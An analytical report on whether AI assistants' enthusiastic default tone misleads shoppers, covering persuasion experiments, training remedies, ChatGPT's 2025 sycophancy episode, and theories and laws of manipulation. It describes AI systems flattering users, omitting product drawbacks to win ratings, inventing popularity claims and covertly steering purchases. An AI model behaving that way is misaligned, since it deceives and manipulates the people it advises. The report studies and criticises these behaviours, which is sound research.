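In another experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The model was instructed to explain what donations achieve, so factual persuasion can change how much real money people give, at least by a small amount.

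Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' influence on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring for purchases than for politics, because a voter has time to return to their earlier view before an election, while a buyer may be left with the wrong product after the influence fades.

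#### How far politics resembles shopping

In a political argument, nearly all of a persuader's facts support one side. A model that lists 37 points in favour of a policy and none against it is giving a one-sided selection, even if its prose is dry. The political results therefore suggest that one-sided selection can be strongly persuasive without promotional wording.

The bookshop results are partly consistent with this. The sponsored books got much longer descriptions than the others, but those descriptions scored 7 percentile points lower on LIWC's measure of analytical language. Salvi and colleagues point out that this differs from earlier findings about evidence-based persuasion. The difference makes sense because there are statistics to cite about immigration or housing, while whether somebody will enjoy a novel is largely a matter of taste. A vacuum cleaner is somewhere in between,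 since its weight and running time are facts but whether it is "a joy to use" is an opinion.

### Advertisements written by models

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, participants preferred AI advertisements to human ones when both used standard persuasion principles. The preference was strongest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and to what other people do (62.5%). If models write better sales copy than people do, some of that skill might carry over into their default tone. *LLM-Generated Ads* attributes the preference to more aspirational messages and to words that suited the pictures better. The second explanation is less relevant to an assistant's answer about a vacuum cleaner, which usually consists of text alone.

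Participants who correctly recognised an AI advertisement were 21.2 points less likely to choose it. People may mark an advertisement down once they know AI wrote it, or those who already find it clumsy may be quicker to guess that it came from AI.

None of these experiments compared an advertisement with a plain description, so the results are very weak evidence about whether promotional wording sells more than plain wording.

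### Praising one product and praising everything

Models with orders to sell favour one product over others. A default tone may be spread evenly, and then its effect should be different. A standard model of consumer choice shows why. Suppose somebody is deciding between two vacuum cleaners, A and B, and buying neither. If a and b are how attractive the machines seem compared with buying nothing, then:

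share choosing A = exp(a) ÷ (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

Say that both machines start at 0, and that an upbeat description adds 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The shares are then:

| Description | Buy A | Buy B | Buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain for both | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Upbeat for both | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Upbeat for A only | 45% | 27% | 27% |

Praising both vacuum cleaners increases total sales without favouring either one. The main risk is that people buy something they would have been happier without. Praising only A also takes customers from B, as happened in the bookshop.

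Salvi and colleagues' main result is about which book people chose, so it can't show what would happen if the models praised every book equally. Their offer of a dollar in exchange for the book comes closer, since it measures whether people wanted the book at all. The share who kept the book was 7.4 percentage points higher with persuasion than with placement alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it doesn't show the effect of equal praise, because the models still praised some books and neglected others.

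The default tone doesn't always promote competing products equally, though. People often ask about a single product they have already found, and an assistant that answers "it's a fantastic choice" praises it without mentioning its rivals. The effect on the reader could be much the same as in the last row of the table, even though no advertiser arranged the praise. If the default tone does cause bad purchases, they are likely to follow questions about a single product.

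The results with the instructed models show that people will follow an assistant's steering on small, pleasant choices, usually without noticing. That makes the last step of the pathway, from an answer to a decision, plausible. But 61% is a poor guide to the size of any default effect. Those models had a target, one-sided caveats and a shopper whose tastes they could ask about. A merely cheerful assistant has no target or one-sided caveats, though it can sometimes learn the user's tastes. A sixth version of the shop, with no instructions about tone, could easily have tested the default.

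An experiment on the default tone would also need to count mistakes and not only sales, since an upbeat answer that persuades someone to buy a product they will love has done no harm. Researchers could recruit people for whom a particular product is a bad choice, such as dog owners with thick carpets, and give them one of four answers about it. The answers would be plain or promotional, and would either mention the problem with pet hair or leave it out. The outcome would be the share who buy the machine with their own money. Here are some invented results:

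| Answer | Mentions pet hair | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 50% |
| Promotional | 22% | 65% |

In this example, promotional wording adds 2 points to the error rate when the answer states the drawback and 15 points when it doesn't. Praise and omission together cause more mistakes than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers who tested only fact-matched pairs that included all the drawbacks would find the 2-point increase and conclude that tone hardly matters.

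## Can the tone be reduced without making answers worse?

Developers can try to reduce a promotional tone when they train a model or test it before release, and users can try to reduce it with prompts and settings. Most of these methods change how an answer sounds, but the evidence from purchases suggests that missing drawbacks do more harm than the tone does. A method can therefore reduce the tone and still leave people buying the wrong product.

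### Rating the advice after the purchase

Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, because the rater so far knows the product only from the chatbot's description. They therefore delay the rating. After a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the new television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The customer then rates the service.

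An invented example shows why the delay matters. Suppose a suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and a vacuum cleaner has a 30% chance of having the filter a customer needs. After reading a glowing answer, the customer believes the chance is 90% and buys the machine, expecting an average score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After reading an honest answer, they don't buy it, which scores 0. Immediate ratings are therefore higher for the glowing answer. But the purchase actually scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so delayed ratings are higher for the honest one.

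The simulation will sometimes get the outcome wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do limited harm if the simulator has no access to the conversation, because the chatbot then can't get a better rating by making the product sound better than it is.

In the experiment with 200 people, the half who used a chatbot trained on delayed ratings fared much better:

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Delayed ratings |
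|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The better advice hardly reduced immediate satisfaction. The evidence for this remedy is the strongest of any, because real people made the choices. However, they chose in only ten scenarios, with requirements set by the researchers and chatbot replies generated in advance.

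None of these figures measures tone. The method is meant to prevent what Liang and colleagues call "positive illusion", which includes both exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones. A chatbot that gushed about a suitable product would still get a high rating, so a lot of promotional wording could remain after training. That may be acceptable if omissions cause most of the harm.

A more serious limitation is that somebody has to know, or be able to simulate, how the decision turned out. This is easy when a product table lists the filter, but much harder for a business plan that takes five years to fail. Delaying the rating could also make a chatbot too discouraging. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so talking them out of a good product did not lower a chatbot's rating.

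### Tuning against a human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, worked on tone directly. Their measure, HumT, uses the old language model GPT-2 to estimate how much more likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

HumT = log [ P(text after "he said" or "she said") ÷ P(text after "it said") ]

On a measure of how human-like text is, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. The DumT method tuned Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one.

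The tuned model sounded less human, and its score on the RewardBench test rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Some of that gain came from ordinary preference tuning, since a control model tuned on 500 random pairs reached 0.67. An impersonal style may also raise scores for reasons unrelated to answer quality. In one set of maths problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. The tuned model did worse on the chat questions, where the benchmark's preferred answers tend to sound more human.

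People who compared the two models' answers to 500 questions preferred the tuned model 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some liked the original for being "personable", while others found it "too friendly".

Human-like tone and promotional tone overlap, but they aren't the same. In one example, the original model began an answer about a Bertrand Russell essay with "A great choice!", while the tuned model went straight to the essay. But a product page can be full of superlatives without sounding like a person talking, and a friend who bluntly calls a vacuum cleaner rubbish still sounds very human. HumT also covers only the first 300 characters of a text, which leaves out the phrase "clearly a fantastic choice" in the promotional answer about the vacuum cleaner.

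DumT is good evidence that a small amount of tuning can change a model's manner without making people like it less, but weak evidence that it would make an assistant less promotional. Developers could test that by using the same method on pairs of plain and promotional answers. Both answers in a pair would need to state the same facts, or the model might learn to leave out facts as well as promotional wording.

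### Does a cooler tone cost accuracy?

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on 3,667 chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The researchers also trained two of the models on a cold version of the same replies, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

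Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, doubt that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. They trained models on similar conversations without changing the tone, and accuracy often fell just as much. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on the unchanged conversations lowered the score on school maths problems from 0.39 to 0.25, while the model trained on warm ones scored 0.41. Training on these conversations seems to reduce accuracy by itself, perhaps because long chats are so different from short factual questions.

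This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which also learned from such conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. Size may be part of the explanation, since the cold models were several times larger than Llama 3.1 8B. Rewriting may also have played a part, because a language model rewrote the warm and cold replies but not the unchanged ones, and it may have improved them in ways unrelated to tone. The dispute matters less for promotional tone than for warmth, because neither team found that an assistant needs a warm manner to be accurate.

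The harm from a cooler tone is clearer when people want comfort. On CounselBench, a test of replies to people seeking emotional support, training on the warm replies raised Llama's score from 3.47 to 4.28. Shi and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, whose tone depended on the subject of the conversation, but it scored only 3.36. Keeping warmth for the conversations that need it is a sensible aim, but this attempt didn't achieve it.

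### Prompts and settings

A user or operator can ask for a different tone. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts, from one that called for direct answers without emotional language to one that put emotional connection first. With GPT-4o-mini, the maths score fell steadily from 0.915 to 0.846 as the prompts became warmer. With Llama, a warm prompt raised the maths score from 0.39 to 0.65 but halved the medical reasoning score. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%. Tone instructions evidently have side effects that are hard to predict, and they do little to reduce a model's tendency to agree.

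Prompts can also produce superficial changes. When Cheng and colleagues used a prompt to make Llama less human-like, "A great choice!" became "Good selection!"

Asking an assistant to answer as an expert has mixed effects. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles made answers longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, but less clear and direct. The extra caveats could help a shopper, but the specialist terms could harm their judgement, because technical claims tend to impress people who know little about a product, and the study attributes much of the apparent expertise to style rather than better facts.

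Showing an assistant examples of the desired tone may work better than describing it. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) found that prompts with human-written examples controlled a text's emotion more successfully (a score above 0.74) than prompts that asked the model to reason step by step (0.53). Those prompts were meant to produce particular emotions, so the result may not apply to removing enthusiasm. The same study found that the model's unprompted answers were nearly always neutral for factual requests but joyful for half of the subjective ones. Asking whether a vacuum cleaner is any good is partly subjective, so it may also draw a joyful answer.

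The user's tone probably matters too. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts with and without added emotional wording. Encouraging or joyful wording led to more positive answers than angry or insecure wording did. This is weak evidence because a language model judged the answers, but users can easily leave a word like "amazing" out of a question about a vacuum cleaner.

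ChatGPT has settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, so people who enjoy a cheerful assistant can keep one. The settings don't help people who never open the menu. Even OpenAI's training material includes a sample prompt for writing an announcement that is "practical, not marketing-y".

None of these studies tested asking for drawbacks, the only one of these methods aimed at missing facts. Asking "Who would regret buying this, and why?" should be more likely to bring up the pet hair than telling the assistant to "be less enthusiastic". But a model asked for faults may invent some. A fair test would use products with known drawbacks and count how many the assistant mentions and how many it makes up.

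### How OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone

Some of ChatGPT's warmth was deliberate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default style in an earlier version of the company's published guidelines as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". But an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went much further than OpenAI intended.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

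OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. A few expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reaction. It now says this was the wrong decision and that personality problems should be able to block a launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is similar to the idea behind delayed ratings.

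This ChatGPT update is the best real-world example of user approval apparently making an assistant more flattering, although OpenAI changed several things at once. It concerns praise of the user, so it doesn't show that the same ratings made ChatGPT praise products, but it shows that a popularity test is a poor safeguard against a tone that people like. Public rankings have a similar weakness. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a style adjustment that covers length and formatting but not enthusiasm.

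OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone since then. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and, for October, on the copy in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less "cringe" |
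| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser-style phrases |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer overlong answers |
| October 29 | GPT-6 | More concise, less flattering |

The October update reached people on the free and Go plans, but OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. On the same day, it dropped most of the detailed style guidance from its published guidelines. The notes describe what OpenAI was trying to change but include no measurements of tone, so they don't show how far it succeeded. A count of excessive praise like the one by Vennemeyer and colleagues, taken before and after an update, would be a simple check.

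#### What changed in March

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) prints old and new answers side by side, and they suggest that the improvement was partly superficial. When a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, the old model begins by assuring them that they're "not broken". The new model leaves this out but still flatters the user later in the answer, saying that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" who are thoughtful and emotionally deep.

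Another example is an answer about baseball that OpenAI chose to show off the new model. It ends with a curiosity gap, offering to explain "why this offseason felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update* reports that users on Reddit and elsewhere found these endings annoying and suspected they were meant to keep people chatting. Thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI released an update to reduce such endings, and gave "You'll never believe…" as an example of the phrasing it wanted to cut.

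The reduction in caveats is more worrying for anyone who relies on the answers. OpenAI meant to remove unnecessary ones, such as the long safety preamble in GPT-5.2's answer to a question about archery. OpenAI reports that false statements in areas like medicine and law fell by 19.7% without web search and 26.8% with it, so the smoother answers were not less accurate overall. Gizchina's *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a small drop from 55.4% to 54.1% on HealthBench, a test of health advice, which may have nothing to do with caveats.

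But the rate of false statements doesn't measure missing drawbacks, because an answer that never mentions the pet hair contains no error. Training a model to use fewer caveats could easily remove some useful ones too. Before doing this, a developer should check separately whether the model still mentions the known faults of products and plans.

### Why plainer wording may not be enough

In the invented results for dog owners, removing the promotional tone completely would cut wrong purchases from 65% to 50% when the answer doesn't mention pet hair. Keeping the tone but adding the sentence about pet hair would cut them to 22%. Real figures could be very different, but in *Machine Bullshit*, misleading omissions also hurt simulated shoppers far more than empty rhetoric did.

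The formula for preference tuning suggests why answers would still omit drawbacks after their tone was corrected. Suppose raters who can't see the product data slightly prefer answers that are upbeat and answers that mention no drawbacks, and that each preference adds 0.58 to an answer's reward. With β at 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of each habit by about 3.2. If the developer cancels the reward for upbeat wording, tuning no longer raises the odds of an upbeat answer, but it still raises the odds of an omission by the same factor. A model that left out an important drawback in 20% of its answers before tuning would do so in 44% afterwards. This assumes that the two preferences are independent. If a model can make up for less upbeat wording by omitting more drawbacks, the share would be higher than 44%.

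A developer who measured only promotional words would see none of this and would probably conclude that the problem was solved.

Plain wording could even make an omission harder to notice. Gushing praise gives a suspicious reader a reason to look for drawbacks, whereas a plain list of weights and running times looks like a specification sheet. The bookshop models that Salvi and colleagues told to be subtle hid their sales pitch in a similar way. It would therefore be safer to make the assistant reliably mention the drawbacks that matter to the person asking before toning down its praise.

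## Can a tone that nobody intended count as manipulation?

One objection to calling an assistant's promotional tone manipulative is that manipulation has to be intentional, and nobody chose this tone to sell products. If the objection is right, the tone could still mislead readers, but "manipulation" would be the wrong word for it, and some laws against manipulation might not apply.

### Why intent seems necessary

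Many definitions of manipulation include intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Daniel Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone, without their full awareness or understanding, to achieve a goal.

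The main reason for requiring intent is to leave out accidents. Somebody might buy a vacuum cleaner because the reviewer has a soothing voice, but the reviewer hasn't manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example for AI. A system that is still learning tries an unfamiliar action, which happens to influence a person covertly and harmfully. Even if training would reward that action, it seems wrong to call it manipulation when it has happened only once.

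A default promotional tone does not seem manipulative by this standard. The raters who preferred upbeat answers were trying to pick good ones, the developer wanted satisfied users, and the model has nothing to sell.

### Influence that nobody planned

However, a tone that recurs across many answers is not accidental in the way a one-off action is. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system can learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it, either by imitating manipulative text or because training rewards manipulation. For example, a model may learn to sound authoritative because raters approve of authoritative-sounding answers, even when those answers are wrong.

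Carroll and colleagues separate incentives from intent because a system may never learn to act on an incentive. They say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how it serves an objective. They don't claim that such a system has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible. They suggest that one sign of intent is that a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain its influence on people.

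If a developer repeated the training with raters who disliked phrases like "a joy to use", the phrases would probably become rarer, since training on "Love" reactions made a model more cheerful. The training process therefore adapts to what wins raters' approval, but the finished model usually doesn't adapt, and would go on calling the vacuum cleaner a joy to use whether or not anyone bought it. Whether the tone counts as intended depends on whether the training process is part of the system, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

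A bigger problem for the accusation is that training rewards the model for pleasing a rater, not for getting a reader to buy the machine. The tone may mislead the rater about the quality of the answer, but any effect on a reader's later purchase is a side effect. The chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained to please shoppers is an exception, because it earned higher ratings by making customers too hopeful about what they were buying.

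Carroll and colleagues associate two other elements with manipulation, covertness and harm, and it's unclear whether a promotional tone involves either. Readers can see the superlatives, but few know why they are there. The tone is harmful if it leaves readers worse off than a plain answer would, but nobody has tested whether it does.

### Careless influence

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, doesn't think that manipulation has to be hidden or that the manipulator has to want to mislead anyone. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines it by two conditions, which must both hold:

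1. The manipulator aims to make somebody do, think or feel something, using a particular method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

One of Klenk's examples is a car salesperson who appeals to a buyer's pride by mentioning what their colleagues would think. The buyer may have excellent reasons to choose the car, but the salesperson would have said the same thing if there were none. The tactic would still be manipulation if the buyer saw through it. In another example, a marketing expert who is about to turn 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but begins to have doubts about not having children.

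This account suits a promotional tone better than one based on hidden influence does, because everyone can see the tone. But its first condition still requires an aim, so the objection that nobody intended the tone still applies. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) responds by considering a method of influence's function rather than anyone's intention. Things can have functions that nobody planned, as a heart does, but purely accidental influence still doesn't count as manipulation. Klenk now prefers "indifference" to "carelessness", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators rather than cunning ones.

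In the promotional answer about the vacuum cleaner, "2.6 kg" gives the reader a reason to buy the machine, and the sentence about pet hair gives some readers a reason not to. "A joy to use" gives no reason either way. If the phrase is there because raters liked such phrases, its function is to please, and it counts as manipulative on Klenk's view. The flat answer that leaves out the pet hair could also count, if training favoured answers that mention no drawbacks. It wouldn't count if the model left out the pet hair only because it lacked the information.

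If the model picked up the phrase from product pages, it is less clear whether using it counts as manipulation. A copywriter once used the phrase to sell something, but in the model's answer it may be left over from training and serve no function. Carroll and colleagues would still regard this as a way of learning manipulative behaviour.

The drawback of Klenk's account is that it counts a great deal of harmless behaviour as manipulation. Klenk accepts this, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents steer young children who can't yet follow the reasons. On this view, critics of an answer have to show that it does some harm, not just that it is manipulative.

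The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account is more useful for that purpose. Sunstein considers influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that many innocent influences don't engage reflection either. But under Sunstein's account, an experiment could answer the question about the tone by testing whether readers of the promotional answer think less about the pet hair. Until somebody runs that experiment, it is fairer to call the wording "careless" than "manipulative".

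### Can adults simply discount it?

Another view is that enthusiasm is an ordinary style. Waiters, estate agents and friends all exaggerate, and adults learn to allow for it. If an assistant calls everything fantastic, its praise should be especially easy to discount, because the word carries almost no information.

Discounting works only if the reader knows how freely the speaker praises things. Suppose that half of all vacuum cleaners are good. (All the numbers here are invented.) The chance that a machine is good, once somebody has called it fantastic, is then:

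P(good after praise) = share of good machines praised ÷ (share of good machines praised + share of bad machines praised)

| Speaker | Praises good machines | Praises bad machines | Chance that a praised machine is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful friend | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Gushing assistant | 90% | 80% | 53% |

The praise does no harm to a reader who knows the assistant's habits, because it will barely change their mind. But a reader who trusts the assistant as they would a careful friend will be 86% sure when they should be 53% sure. People who use an assistant every day may learn to allow for this, but someone who asks about only one machine can't see how the assistant describes bad ones.

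Simon doubts that AI persuasion will have large effects in the real world, partly because it's hard to get people's attention. That reason is weaker for shopping advice, because the shopper has asked for the advice.

Discounting the praise also does nothing to restore a drawback that the answer left out.

### Puffery as a legal defence

The argument that adults can discount praise also appears in law. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company argued that its offer was a "mere puff" that nobody was meant to take seriously. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the English Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the company had stated in the advertisement that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity.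 The case still confirmed that sellers aren't bound by claims that are obviously not serious.

American regulators take a similar approach. In 1957 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described puffery as exaggerations about a product's quality that are "reasonably to be expected of a seller" and that nobody can verify precisely. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said it generally won't pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. A claim like "picks up 99% of pet hair" would not count as puffery, because somebody could test it.

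Facts placed next to the praise can change its legal status. In 2000, a US appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a misleading factual claim when the company ran it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. The promotional answer about the vacuum cleaner also mixes praise with specifications, so a court might not treat all of its praise as puffery.

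The defence assumes that people don't rely on such praise, which Rotfeld and Rotzoll's research on shampoo commercials gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that people know a seller is speaking, as the FTC's 1957 wording makes clear. The second assumption is reasonable for a chatbot on a shop's own website, but much less so for a general assistant, which Tormala and Lu's study suggests many people see as a neutral adviser.

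The excuse for puffery is therefore weaker when an assistant praises a product. But a developer needs a defence only if somebody has a case against it, and many of the rules that apply to sellers may not cover an assistant with no seller behind it. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about a vacuum cleaner and then buys it from a shop has no contract with OpenAI for the vacuum cleaner.

### Consumer law

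Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be misleading without intent. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person, and whether or not the company meant to mislead. Lack of intent is therefore no defence by itself for a promotional tone. The directive does allow the "common and legitimate advertising practice" of exaggeration, but that exception doesn't cover an assistant's default answers, because they aren't advertisements.

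The directive covers only traders' practices that are directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, which is the harder condition to meet. In 2013 the same court held that the directive didn't apply to a newspaper publisher that had printed sponsored articles without labelling them properly, because the publisher wasn't promoting its own product. A developer that isn't paid when its assistant praises another company's vacuum cleaner could argue even more strongly that the directive doesn't apply. A shop that runs its own chatbot couldn't argue this, and a developer that takes a fee on each sale would find it much harder.

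Where the directive does apply, omissions matter more than promotional wording. It prohibits traders from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The trouble with pet hair might count as material information, depending on how serious it is and what the customer has asked.

In the US, the FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, on a matter that affects their choices. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require intent, although courts still treat it as key evidence. Willis also warns that personalised marketing is difficult to police because a company may be unable to monitor or recover all the versions people saw. Assistants pose the same problem because they write a new answer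 for each person. American free-speech law protects ordinary speech more strongly than advertising, so the FTC would find it hard to act against unpaid praise.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the objection that manipulation requires intent. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before lawmakers had agreed the final text, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed using intent to separate systems that manipulate people incidentally from those the Act should ban.

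The final Act is broader than that suggests, covering techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Its preamble says the company need not have intended the harm. The Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because human feedback rewards them. Carroll and colleagues raised much the same concern.

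A court could also infer a purpose from the circumstances. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at the designers' or users' intentions, the product's purpose, or the effects a company could have foreseen, as in negligence cases. The excuse that nobody intended the tone has grown weaker since ChatGPT's sycophantic update in April 2025, which gave developers good reason to expect that training on users' approval can distort an assistant's manner.

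All the elements of the ban have to be present, and an ordinary shopping answer would fail at least one of them:

| Element of the ban | Promotional wording with all the facts | Plain wording with a serious drawback left out |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful, since the praise is in plain sight | Possible, if training favoured the omission |
| Appreciably impairs an informed decision | Unproven | Likely, if the drawback matters to the reader |
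| Leads to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Unproven | Plausible |
| Significant harm | Very unlikely for a vacuum cleaner | Unlikely for a vacuum cleaner, possible for medicine or savings |

The preamble also says that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. It counts harm that builds up over time, so someone could argue that millions of slightly worse purchases add up to significant harm, but nobody has measured such a loss. The ban is much more likely to apply to an assistant that talks people into a ruinous investment than to one that overpraises household appliances.

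### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a broader regulation that applies directly in every member state. It keeps the substance of the old rules on misleading actions and omissions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) still described it as a proposal on December 1. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, and the Commission could in some cases fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

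Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". A company couldn't avoid the ban by showing that it meant no harm, because the test is what the interface is likely to do. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar one in the existing Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. But lawmakers had things like misleading buttons and menus in mind, and it's unclear whether the adjectives in an assistant's answer are part of its interface.

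The proposal also bans ten specific designs. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which describes a leaked draft, one is making false or unfounded claims about a product's availability or popularity. A shop's chatbot that made up a vacuum cleaner's popularity, as the one in *Machine Bullshit* did, would break such a rule, but none of the ten bans concerns vague praise.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act is more likely to cover ChatGPT's teaser endings than its superlatives. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so a company could break the rules without selling anything. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal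 (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it mostly requires companies only to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Many people will never look for an off switch, and ChatGPT's tone settings have the same weakness.

### What developers' own rules say

Developers' written rules are stricter about selective facts than the law is. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, and gave selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as examples of steering. OpenAI also told the models not to flatter users, and not to mislead them by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding.

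Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements or "selective emphasis". That is close to a ban on paltering. The constitution also rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, but allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. "You'll enjoy how light it is" might be allowed if the machine is light.

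Both documents use words that imply intent, such as "deliberately" and "try". A model that leaves out the pet hair because training made such omissions common may not be trying to do anything. The rules describe well how the assistant should behave, but a developer that checked only for deliberate deception would miss these omissions. To catch them, it would have to measure what readers learn from the answers.

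The rules on advertising are designed for deliberate promotion, not for a promotional tone that nobody intended. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT says. The test began the next month with adults in the US on the free and Go plans. Anthropic said in February that Claude would remain free of ads and of product placements that users hadn't asked for. Google has shown ads with some of the AI-written answers in its search engine since 2024.

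Keeping advertisers out of the answers should prevent the kind of steering that Salvi and colleagues produced in their bookshop, where "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the models' influence. But it doesn't remove a promotional tone that the answers had before there were any advertisers. An assistant could call a vacuum cleaner "a fantastic choice" without any advertiser's influence, directly above a labelled advertisement for the same machine. The company would have kept its promise, but the advertiser would still get a free endorsement from a source that many readers consider neutral.
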